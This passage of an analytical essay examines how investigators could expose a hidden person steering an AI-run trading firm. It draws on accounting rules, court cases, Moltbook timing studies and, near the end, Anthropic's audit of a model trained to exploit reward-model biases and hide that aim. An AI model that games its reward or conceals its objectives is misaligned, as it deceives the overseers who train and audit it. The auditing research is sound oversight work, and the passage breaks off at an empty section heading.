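Each kind of record can have an innocent explanation. A parent company, for example, may pay for hosting just because it gets a discount. IFRS 10 treats a firm's dependence on another party for critical technology as a sign that that party may have more than a passive interest, but not as proof of power. The evidence of control is stronger when several records point to the same person. If R's card pays a $2,000 monthly hosting bill, R's phone can reset the administrator password and R's consultancy takes 60% of the profit, R will find it hard to claim to be an ordinary consultant.

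Changes to the instructions are most useful in the instruction variant, and administrator accounts are most useful in the reserve variant. In the design variant, the launch documents and the payments may be the only links to R. An auditor who reviewed only the current year would see the payments but might never open the launch documents that explain them.

### New guidance on AI agents

The FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. Its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance covers the AI tools that auditors use in their own work and is written for the technical teams that build them. It does not cover clients that an AI agent runs.

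FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) draws some distinctions that would still help in auditing R's firm. It separates the prompts a system's designers write beforehand from what people enter while it is running, and it identifies "control points", where a person decides whether the system may continue. An auditor could map the trading firm in a similar way, with R's original goals in the first group, R's morning edits in the second and the $50,000 approval rule as a control point. The map would also need an entry for rights that nobody has used, since these may leave no trace in the system's daily operation.

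The guidance also warns that an agent's understanding of its goal may drift as it repeatedly condenses its original instructions to save space. An agent might therefore start to favour a supplier without any human telling it to. A sudden change in the firm's purchases is a reason to check the instruction history, but does not prove that a hidden controller has stepped in.

### Control without liability, and control without returns

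If R's consultancy had to consolidate the trading firm, and the firm owed its suppliers $2 million, that debt would appear in the consultancy's accounts. But to make the consultancy pay, the suppliers would need a separate legal ground, such as a guarantee, fraud or a director's breach of duty. They could use the accounts to help find R, and R's editing rights might be evidence for a claim that R was a shadow director, but a court would apply its own test, not the accounting rules.

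The accounting test can also miss people whom the law would catch. A shadow director does not have to earn anything from the company, but under IFRS 10, someone who rewrites an agent's goals every day and receives no return does not control the firm. The standard defines returns broadly enough to include benefits such as access to another firm's proprietary knowledge, so R could not escape the test simply by taking information about competitors' prices instead of fees. The test would be harder to apply to someone who used the firm for a political purpose or to harm a rival.

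R could also take a return that an auditor cannot trace. The firm might pay a fair-looking price to a supplier owned by R's friend, who later gives R cash. IFRS 10 requires a company to count the interests of people it can direct to act on its behalf, even without a contract. But the auditor must first discover the friendship, which may not appear in the firm's accounts or the agent's logs. Many small private companies do not need an audit, so a careful controller might avoid one by keeping the firm small.

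## Courts that looked behind software: Quoine and Ooki DAO

A firm too small to need an audit can still end up in court, where a judge may have to decide whose knowledge or control lay behind its software. Two cases about programs simpler than an AI agent show how judges approach this. One concerned a trading program in Singapore, and the other an American trading platform whose founders had handed control to anonymous users, who exercised it by voting.

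### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal set out the facts of the first case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its principal market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other users have someone to deal with. B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market-maker there. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which set prices based on the 20 best orders on the exchange.

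Boonen foresaw that the exchange might one day have too few orders for the program to read. He therefore gave it a fallback price, at which it would sell one ether for 10 bitcoin. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. The fallback came into use through a chain of errors:

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which lost its source of outside prices and stopped placing orders.
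2. Over the next six days the remaining orders ran down.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few orders left that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.
4. B2C2's program had too few orders to read and was using Boonen's fallback, so the best price available was about 10 bitcoin.

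B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for more than 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

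The trial judge compared the software with a kitchen blender. The person who fills a blender and switches it on knows at that moment what it will do. With trading software, he reasoned, the programmer is responsible for how it works and finished that job earlier. The judge therefore looked at what Boonen knew when writing the relevant part of the program.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed but extended the period, holding that a court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew at any point from programming until the contract is made. Otherwise someone could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and avoid the consequences because they had not known of the mistake when they wrote the code.

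Two academic critics had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake. It asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

The judges found that he did not. Boonen had lowered the fallback twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the appeal court rejected its separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it.

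The majority also rejected the defence because they thought the two traders had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. They acknowledged that this reason alone might have settled the point at common law, so the result did not rest only on the rule about programmers.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's approach left out the most important evidence, the state of the market when the trades took place. A human trader who was offered 250 times the normal price would have looked at the market and realised that something had gone wrong. Lord Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and thought parties should not lose the protection of the law of mistake because they let computers trade for them.

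Lord Mance proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought this showed that the error was obvious to anyone who looked. The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such an error would not have sent it.

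The majority's rule gives traders more certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and buyers need to know that such sales will stand. Lord Mance answered that courts could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would harm an innocent buyer.

The dissenting judge's result seems fairer, and his test does not depend on how the program works. But the test concerns an imaginary trader, so a court could apply it without finding out who wrote or ran the software. The majority's rule is more useful for exposing a hidden controller because it requires the parties to investigate a real person.

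### Why the rule needs a deterministic program

The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed that number, and a court could ask him why. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind matters when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

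AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can answer the same prompt in different ways. Its operator can switch off most of that randomness, but the court's reasoning still would not cover the agent. The judges also described a deterministic program as one that cannot develop its own responses to new conditions. Without the randomness, an agent might give the same answer every time, but one that no human chose or foresaw. An agent with a memory also changes as it trades, so it may never receive exactly the same input twice.

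The rule can still apply when a human gave the agent a specific instruction. If a person prompted the agent to accept any obvious pricing error before the seller notices, that person knew what type of mistake the agent would exploit. It doesn't matter that the agent chooses the seller and words the order.

The harder case is an agent that has only a general goal, such as buying cheaply, and works out for itself that pricing errors are profitable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unpredictability of agents is itself a foreseeable risk, because the law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. But that argument concerns a deployer's duty to take care, whereas under *Quoine* the programmer must have known, or been in a position to know, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer. A general awareness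 that agents sometimes make strange deals falls well short of that.

If an agent improvises, a court applying the majority's rule may therefore find that nobody knew anything. Lord Mance's test would avoid this result, as would Delaware's proposed presumption that an AI-run company knows whatever its agent could work out, but neither would identify the person behind the agent.

### A misplaced decimal point

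Suppose a supplier means to sell voltage regulators to R's trading firm at $8.40 each but lists them at $0.84. The agent orders 5,000 of them for $4,200 instead of $42,000, and the supplier wants to cancel. The supplier starts from a stronger position than Quoine did because this mistake is about the price, which is a term of the contract, but it still has to show what somebody at the firm knew.

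In the instruction variant, R notices the error that morning and tells the agent to order before the supplier corrects it. The contractor who wrote the agent's goals knew nothing of the error, but *Quoine* also covers the person running the program, which fairly describes R. The firm would probably lose the contract.

In the design variant, the result depends on the goals R wrote for the agent. If R told it to immediately accept any price at least 80% below the market, a court might infer that R meant to exploit errors. R could reply that clearance sales also produce low prices. If R told it only to buy cheaply, R is in much the same position as Boonen.

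In the reserve variant, R did not write the goals and has not seen the order. R could have stopped the purchase, but that does not mean R knew about it. The supplier would probably fail under the majority's rule, however obvious the error was.

A supplier who won would only escape the contract, because the rule treats R's knowledge as the firm's and does not make R personally liable. The dispute would still be dangerous for R, since the supplier would have good reason to ask the court for the agent's prompt history. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to outsiders, because Boonen was a director of B2C2 as well as its programmer. The judges did not have to decide whether a company knows what an outside contractor, or the developer of a rented AI model, knew.

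### The founders who gave away their keys

The second case began with an attempt to remove the operator from a business. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, an American company whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The software was a set of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, set out the history in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022).

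According to the complaint, bZeroX kept administrator keys that let it rewrite the code, suspend trading, block withdrawals and redirect customers' funds. It used the keys in February 2020 to stop trading after anonymous users manipulated prices on the platform.

In August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs a project through blockchain code and votes. Holders of the project's digital tokens could vote in proportion to their holdings. A founder had told users that the change would make the business "future-proof". When regulators asked it to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

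The DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, ran the same software as before, charged the same kinds of fees and still advertised that it did not check customers' identities. Although the founders had given up the keys, they still set the agenda. The day after the transfer, they proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, and the token holders approved it.

### Suing an organisation with no address

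In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner that included a $250,000 penalty, and sued Ooki DAO for continuing the same illegal trading. The CFTC argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, as many informal clubs are, and that only token holders who had voted on how to run the software were members.

*Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) explains that the CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself, not the individual voters, and that the DAO had no postal address. The CFTC therefore delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (Morgan Lewis, 2022) reports that Judge William Orrick accepted this method on 20 December 2022.

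Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the CFTC won by default. *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, imposed a penalty of $643,542, the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. Judge Orrick also ordered the DAO's website removed, because that might be the only way to make his ban on further violations effective. According to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), the order also covered outside companies that hosted the site or registered its web address.

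An order to the hosts could work even though the voters were anonymous. Such an order could also work against an AI agent whose controller a court could not identify, if the agent depended on a company within the court's reach.

### Is voting control?

Four technology groups that filed arguments in the case said that voting did not amount to operating the platform, since token holders did not open trades for customers. Orrick replied that the token holders controlled the keys, which controlled the software. His reply is persuasive for the token holders as a group, because their vote could stop all trading, but much less so for a person with a handful of tokens.

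The ruling is also a weak precedent, legal experts told Blockworks (*Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*). Because no defendant appeared in court, Orrick took the CFTC's properly pleaded facts as true. He declined to adopt the findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted.

The strongest criticism came from one of the CFTC's own commissioners. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, Mersinger (2022) described two token holders, only one of whom votes on a single matter unrelated to trading law. Under the CFTC's rule, the one who voted would be liable for the DAO's violations and the other would not. Even someone who voted for the DAO to obey the law would be liable. Mersinger also found no basis for the rule in the statute. The CFTC had relied on state-law cases between private parties, including one about a broken leg.

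Mersinger would instead have held the founders liable for aiding and abetting. They knew how the software worked, set up the DAO to run it and continued to promote it. This approach is better because it bases liability on what each person knew and did. The National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* describes another proposal, by the investment firm Haun Ventures, to hold liable only people who supported the unlawful action.

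Neither alternative deals with a large holder who has influence without voting. Suppose one person owns 40% of the tokens and never votes, but everyone knows that proposals this person dislikes will fail. The CFTC's definition would exclude that person but include someone who voted once with a single token.

### The FATF test

FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, has a test that could cover the silent holder. Its October 2021 guidance covers cryptocurrency services said to have no operator. Under the guidance, software is not itself a regulated business, but the people who created or run a service may be if they have "control or sufficient influence" over it, even if parts of the service are automated.

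FATF suggests looking at who controls the assets or the software, who has a continuing business relationship with the users, who profits, and who can set or change the service's parameters. An upgrade key is good evidence that its holder can change the parameters, and a share of the fees is evidence of profit. A large block of votes may give its owner enough influence even without a key.

The test applies to services that handle virtual assets, so it would not directly cover a dealer in electronic components, but it is a useful guide to what R might try next. Suppose R gives a DAO with 1,000 tokens the right to edit the agent's prompt, and secretly keeps 510 of the tokens in several anonymous accounts. On paper a community controls the agent, but R can win every vote. An investigator would need to trace the accounts to R, perhaps through the payments that funded them.

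### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily link a deposit to a later withdrawal. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to alter its main smart contracts, so no one held keys to them and no vote could stop them from running.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Six users challenged the decision. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

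Two of the developers, however, were convicted. In May 2024 a Dutch court found Alexey Pertsev guilty of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, reasoning that the software worked as he and his colleagues had designed it to. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Prosecutors in Storm's case also relied on what the developers had continued to run, such as the website through which most people used the service.

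### Who can change a system, and who wrote it

These cases involve two separate facts about a piece of software: who wrote it, and who can still change it.

| Software | Who wrote it | Who could change it later | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B2C2's trading program | Boonen | B2C2 | The court treated Boonen's knowledge as B2C2's |
| The bZx platform before August 2021 | bZeroX | bZeroX | The company and its founders paid a penalty |
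| The same platform under Ooki DAO | bZeroX | Token holders, by vote | The court penalised the DAO and ordered its website shut down |
| Tornado Cash's main contracts | Its developers | Nobody | Sanctions on the code failed, but courts convicted two developers |

Whether control of the system or its author's state of mind matters more depends on what the court wants to do. An order to stop breaking the law is useful only against someone who can change or shut down the system. But a court can punish the author of a harmful design even after the author has lost all control, if there is proof of what the author knew and intended.

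In the instruction variant, R can still change the agent, and R's messages cause the agent's purchases. A court could order R to stop and also hold R responsible for any past instructions that were unlawful.

In the reserve variant, R wrote nothing, but has the equivalent of bZeroX's keys. R is therefore a suitable person to receive an order to correct the agent's conduct. But holding the keys is weaker evidence that R is responsible for what the agent has already done, because R, unlike bZeroX, has never used them.

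In the design variant, R is in a similar position to Tornado Cash's developers. Ordering R to change the agent would achieve nothing, because R no longer has access. A claimant would have to rely on what R intended when writing the preference for R's supplier, and on the consulting fees R still receives. The claim would be strongest for purchases that follow directly from that preference, and weaker for a practice the agent developed two years later from its own trading.

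R's agent is also easier to stop than Tornado Cash's contracts, which run on thousands of computers around the world. An AI agent usually needs a particular server and often a rented model, so an order to its hosts could stop it even if nobody could edit its goals.

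## People found behind supposed AI: Nate, Diella and Moltbook

In *Quoine* and the Ooki DAO case, everyone agreed that software had carried out the trades. But with some supposed AIs, people may be doing the work or telling the software what to do each time. Nate (an American shopping app), Diella (an Albanian minister) and Moltbook (a social network for AI agents) show what outsiders can learn from a company's workforce, from access to a system and from the timing of its actions.

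### Nate's purchasing assistants

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. The company promised that its app would let people skip the checkout on any shopping website. A user who found a pair of trainers tapped "buy", and AI supposedly chose the size, entered the address and card details, and confirmed the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him over the same conduct. They allege that people placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

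According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Nate raised over $42 million. Two investors put in $4 million each in the spring of 2020, and a second round brought in about $34 million the following year. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares.

In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often humans had to intervene. He replied that "success" ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that workers were then completing virtually all orders manually. In June 2021, as the second round closed, an employee told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The investor had asked specifically about human involvement, and Saniger's pitch document described an assistant that worked "without human intervention", though a defence lawyer could argue that his 2020 answer referred to successful purchases rather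 than automated ones.

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate had a hidden workforce of hundreds of contractors, or "purchasing assistants", in a call centre in the Philippines. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. They say that in late 2021 he also had engineers build bots, simpler programs that could use only the websites they had been trained on, after telling investors that Nate did not need them.

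The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations, and that Nate kept a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders promptly. One investor tested the app and the purchase went through, but that proves little if Nate knew who was testing it.

Placing many orders at once from unfamiliar accounts would have revealed more. Saniger had told an investor that an average order took 10 seconds. If a worker needed three minutes per order and 50 workers were on shift, they could finish one investor's order in three minutes, but 1,000 simultaneous orders would take them an hour. Such a delay would suggest that people were processing the orders, although an overloaded server could also cause it.

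In June 2022, the technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI before the authorities did. The company then failed to complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023. Much of the evidence the authorities describe is internal, such as the Slack message, the dashboard and the engineers' regular reports to Saniger.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger can live in Spain on a $250,000 bond while he awaits trial. *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says both cases were still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and a status conference was set for 5 November 2026. The firm describes it as the first case about false AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

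Nate allegedly hid its workers, but Saniger, who controlled it, was openly the chief executive. The contractors bought what customers had chosen and had no say in running the company. At R's trading firm, a real AI agent does the work and the person controlling it is hidden. R can steer the agent without a call centre, because one line in the system prompt can direct thousands of orders.

The legal approach could still be useful against R. To prove fraud, prosecutors need to show only that Saniger knowingly or recklessly misled investors about the technology, not that he was a shadow or de facto director. If R's firm raised money by claiming that its agent worked without human direction, while R rewrote the prompt most mornings, investors might have a similar claim. The claim would first be against whoever made the statement, probably the nominee. To extend it to R, investors would need evidence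 that R was behind the statement.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI intended to fight corruption in government purchasing. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for Information Society had first developed Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, prosecutors were investigating the agency.

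Diella's title does not establish that it could legally award a contract, and VITAL's supposed board seat in Hong Kong is a reason for caution. The legal act that created Diella's post and the signatures on contract awards would be better evidence of its power. If an award takes effect only when an official signs it, Diella is an adviser, whatever its rank. An official who signs every recommendation without reading it would be in much the same position as R's nominee.

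ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators suspect the agency of involvement in a scheme to rig tenders, the competitions for public contracts. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which covers the findings of an international network of investigative journalists, also reports suspected cooperation with a criminal group. ABC Color still called the scheme alleged on 17 September 2026, so the accusations had not yet been proved.

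These allegations concern people and tenders and are not evidence that anyone manipulated Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That accusation could be true even if the software worked as its designers intended.

Someone can rig a tender without touching the AI that evaluates the bids. Suppose an official wants a certain company to supply 500 laptops and writes a specification that only that company's laptop meets. An AI that compares the bids fairly against the specification would recommend that company. Its instructions and logs would show no sign of tampering, and the result might seem more trustworthy because a machine had produced it.

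Knowing who built an AI gives investigators a list of people to question. An agency that runs an AI can normally steer it, but investigators would still have to connect a specific change to the system with a specific tender. If the agency keeps the only logs, the people under suspicion control the evidence, so a copy held by an independent body would be more reliable.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

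Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and had founded a religion based on crustaceans. Most ran on OpenClaw, a free program with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule to check the site and decide whether to post.

The claim that only agents were posting soon looked doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found the site's database open to anyone. About 17,000 human accounts were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found that people could use the database to post as any agent. These findings did not establish who actually wrote the posts.

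Li therefore looked at timing. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, a score above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed.

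Four invented accounts with five posts each show how the measure works and how it can fail.

| Account | Hours between posts | Average | Standard deviation | Score | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent on a schedule | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| An agent prompted by hand | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| A scheduled agent whose owner's laptop was off for a day | 4, 4, 4, 28 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 1.04 | Human-influenced |
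| A person who writes every post and uses a timer to publish them | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | Autonomous |

The first two accounts post equally often on average, and the score separates them correctly. It gets the other two wrong.

Li could score only the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts (17.6%) that had at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% fell into the autonomous classes, 29.9% were mixed and 54.8% appeared human-influenced. Li also traced six topics that had attracted wide attention, including consciousness and the crustacean religion. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with irregular ones.

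### What the outage revealed

The security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. When it reopened on 3 February, every agent had lost its login, and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li calls this a 44-hour outage, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

The outage is Li's main evidence that the method works, because Li had no list of known human-prompted accounts to check it against. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first. Timing had no significant connection with the promotional and other content markers Li examined, or with the kind of person who owned the agent.

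That conclusion is shaky. Elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a rise in the autonomous share after the restart by saying scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. Every agent also needed a person to reconnect it, so a quick return shows only that the owner was paying attention. The owner might then have left the agent to write its own posts.

The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li removes intervals shorter than one second but does not mention removing the gap that the outage created. Suppose a scheduled agent posted ten times before the outage and ten times after it, always four hours apart except for a 68-hour gap during the outage. Its score would be about 1.9, well inside the human-influenced range. Some of the 54.8% may be agents like this.

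### Other tests of the same site

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same cut-off to 10,659 agents and flagged 20.1% as human-influenced. The difference from the earlier result is smaller than it looks, because only about 39% of the agents had enough posts to score, and the rule flagged roughly half of those. A second test, which looked for signs of a human routine such as few posts overnight and long inactive periods, flagged 8.8% of the sample, or about 23% of the agents with enough posts. Two reasonable timing tests therefore gave very different results for the same agents.

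Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, argues that very regular posting can prove automation but irregular posting cannot prove that a human is involved. An agent may post irregularly because it replies to mentions, reaches a posting limit, or sometimes runs on schedule without posting. People can also disturb the timing without affecting the content. For example, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents every 20 minutes and restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems.

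Speed can be better evidence of automation than regularity. Lewis found that an agent called eudaemon_0 had published two comments, each over 700 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is too fast for anyone to have typed and posted them by hand.

This casts doubt on one of Li's examples. Li traces the consciousness debate to a 28 January post about error correction and suggests that a person composed it carefully. The post appears to come from an agent called Dominus, which Lewis found publishing substantial comments 0.43 seconds apart that night. Li's measure ignored comments, so it missed this. A person may still have prompted the original post, but Dominus could clearly post automatically.

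Even proof that an agent is automated would not prove that it is independent of its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour on Moltbook depends on files its human owner writes, which set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts every four hours may be promoting its owner's cryptocurrency each time. The timing of posts can reveal ongoing instruction given by hand, but not design control.

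Moltbook's operators could steer the agents too. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents regularly fetched a checklist from the site's server and followed it. After the operators redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until the operators made it an explicit step on the list. They could therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents with one edit, without the agents' owners doing anything.

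### Patterns that point to a particular person

Timing is more useful for finding a controller when several accounts act together. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator running a script. However, the comments were more varied than Li expected from a single operator. Similarly, if R secretly ran five trading firms, a supplier might notice that all five changed their orders within minutes of each other.

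An agent may also resemble its owner. Luo and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its owner's Twitter posts and found a statistically significant link on 37 of 43 features, such as topics, mood and punctuation. The strongest correlation was only 0.174, where 1 is a perfect match. That is far too weak to identify R among many people, but it might slightly strengthen the case against someone already suspected.

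Agents' disclosures are a more promising lead. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances. R's agent writes to suppliers every day, and one sentence revealing who prefers supplier K could be enough to start an investigation. The suppliers would have that sentence in their own email archives, where R could not delete it.

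### Which evidence would expose R

The three kinds of evidence fail in different circumstances. The table also includes a version of the instruction variant in which R sends the daily instructions by script.

| How R steers | Workforce and payroll | Access to the system | Behaviour over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, most mornings | Little use, since R needs no staff | Strong, if investigators can link the account to R | Useful, if changes follow R's routine |
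| By script, every day | Little use | Strong, because the script still needs a login | Weak, because the timing looks automatic |
| By goals written once | Little use | Only old records can help | No new instructions to detect |
| By an unused veto | Little use | Strong evidence of the power, but not of its use | No interventions to detect |

Payroll evidence is useful when people secretly do the AI's work, as they allegedly did at Nate. In R's firm it could mislead, because an empty payroll supports the story that the agent runs everything. The consulting fees are worth tracing, but that requires an audit of payments rather than a count of workers.

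The timing of the firm's actions could expose R as long as R sends instructions by hand. Suppose the firm changes suppliers only between 8:00 and 8:40 on weekdays, and never during the two weeks a year when R is on holiday. A supplier could see this pattern in its own order book without access to the agent. R could hide the pattern with a script that sends instructions at random times of day.

But even if a script delivers R's decisions, they still depend on what R knows. A supplier that suspected R could tell R alone that a certain part would soon be scarce. If the agent ordered 20,000 of them the next morning, R had probably passed on the news. The supplier would need to repeat the test with different parts, since the agent might have had its own reasons for one large order. The test would fail if the script chose the suppliers itself and R told it nothing new, because R would have moved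 from ongoing instruction to design control.

Access is the most durable of the three, and Moltbook's mass logout suggests a way to test it. Under a court order, the hosting company could cancel every human login to R's firm at once, leave the agent running, and record who asked to regain access. The Moltbook result was hard to interpret because the agents lost their logins too.

In the instruction variant, R would need access again by the next morning and might send the nominee to ask for it, but investigators could then watch who used the new login. In the reserve variant, R might not notice for months, so a list of the cancelled accounts would be more useful than waiting for someone to return. In the design variant, nobody would need to come back, because the agent would keep buying from R's supplier. Investigators would have to examine its goals, or the model itself, to find out why.

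## Inspecting the model and its records: Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Design control is easiest to find when the controller wrote it down. If R put the preference for a certain supplier into the agent's standing goals, anyone with access to those goals can read it. But if R trained the preference into the model, it may exist only in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can see it just by looking at them.

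In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tested whether auditors could find something similar. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, then asked four teams of people to identify the aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of the four teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

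### How the model got its aim

The aim concerned reward models, which are programs that score an AI model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on a freely available model, following the same three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents, which claimed that reward models have about 50 odd biases. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film.
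2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases. Another bias favoured needless decimal places, so the model might write that July has 31.0 days.
3. They trained it not to reveal the aim under questioning.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those too. It had apparently learned to seek high scores in general, beyond the particular habits they had taught it. A preference that R trained into an agent might likewise appear in purchases R never thought about, giving an examiner more places to look.

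### Three ways to look for a hidden aim

Behavioural tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors can ask a model about its aims, but one trained to conceal them will usually deny having any. They can also write the opening words of its answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original experiment, 1.2% of the messages the model wrote in the user's role revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% of its continuations of a third-person description of an AI assistant.

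Even at a rate of 1.2%, an auditor who drew 200 independent samples would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing answer, but would still have to recognise it. In the replication, however, both techniques almost always failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

Auditors with more access can search the training data, the examples the model learned from. A semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, so someone who had noticed the needless decimals could search for text about how AI models write numbers and find the invented documents. In R's case, the equivalent might be a file of example orders that always go to supplier K.

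Interpretability means studying the calculations inside a model while it produces an answer. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits these calculations into "features", each of which tends to become active with certain kinds of content. In the replication, one feature was active both when the model processed the invented documents and when it recommended films, added decimals or encouraged people to vote. This suggests that these seemingly unrelated oddities had a common cause. However, the feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers did not test whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

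An outsider who can only exchange messages with R's agent is limited to behavioural tests. To use the other two methods, an investigator would need the training data or the weights, and might need a court order to get them.

### How often audits succeed

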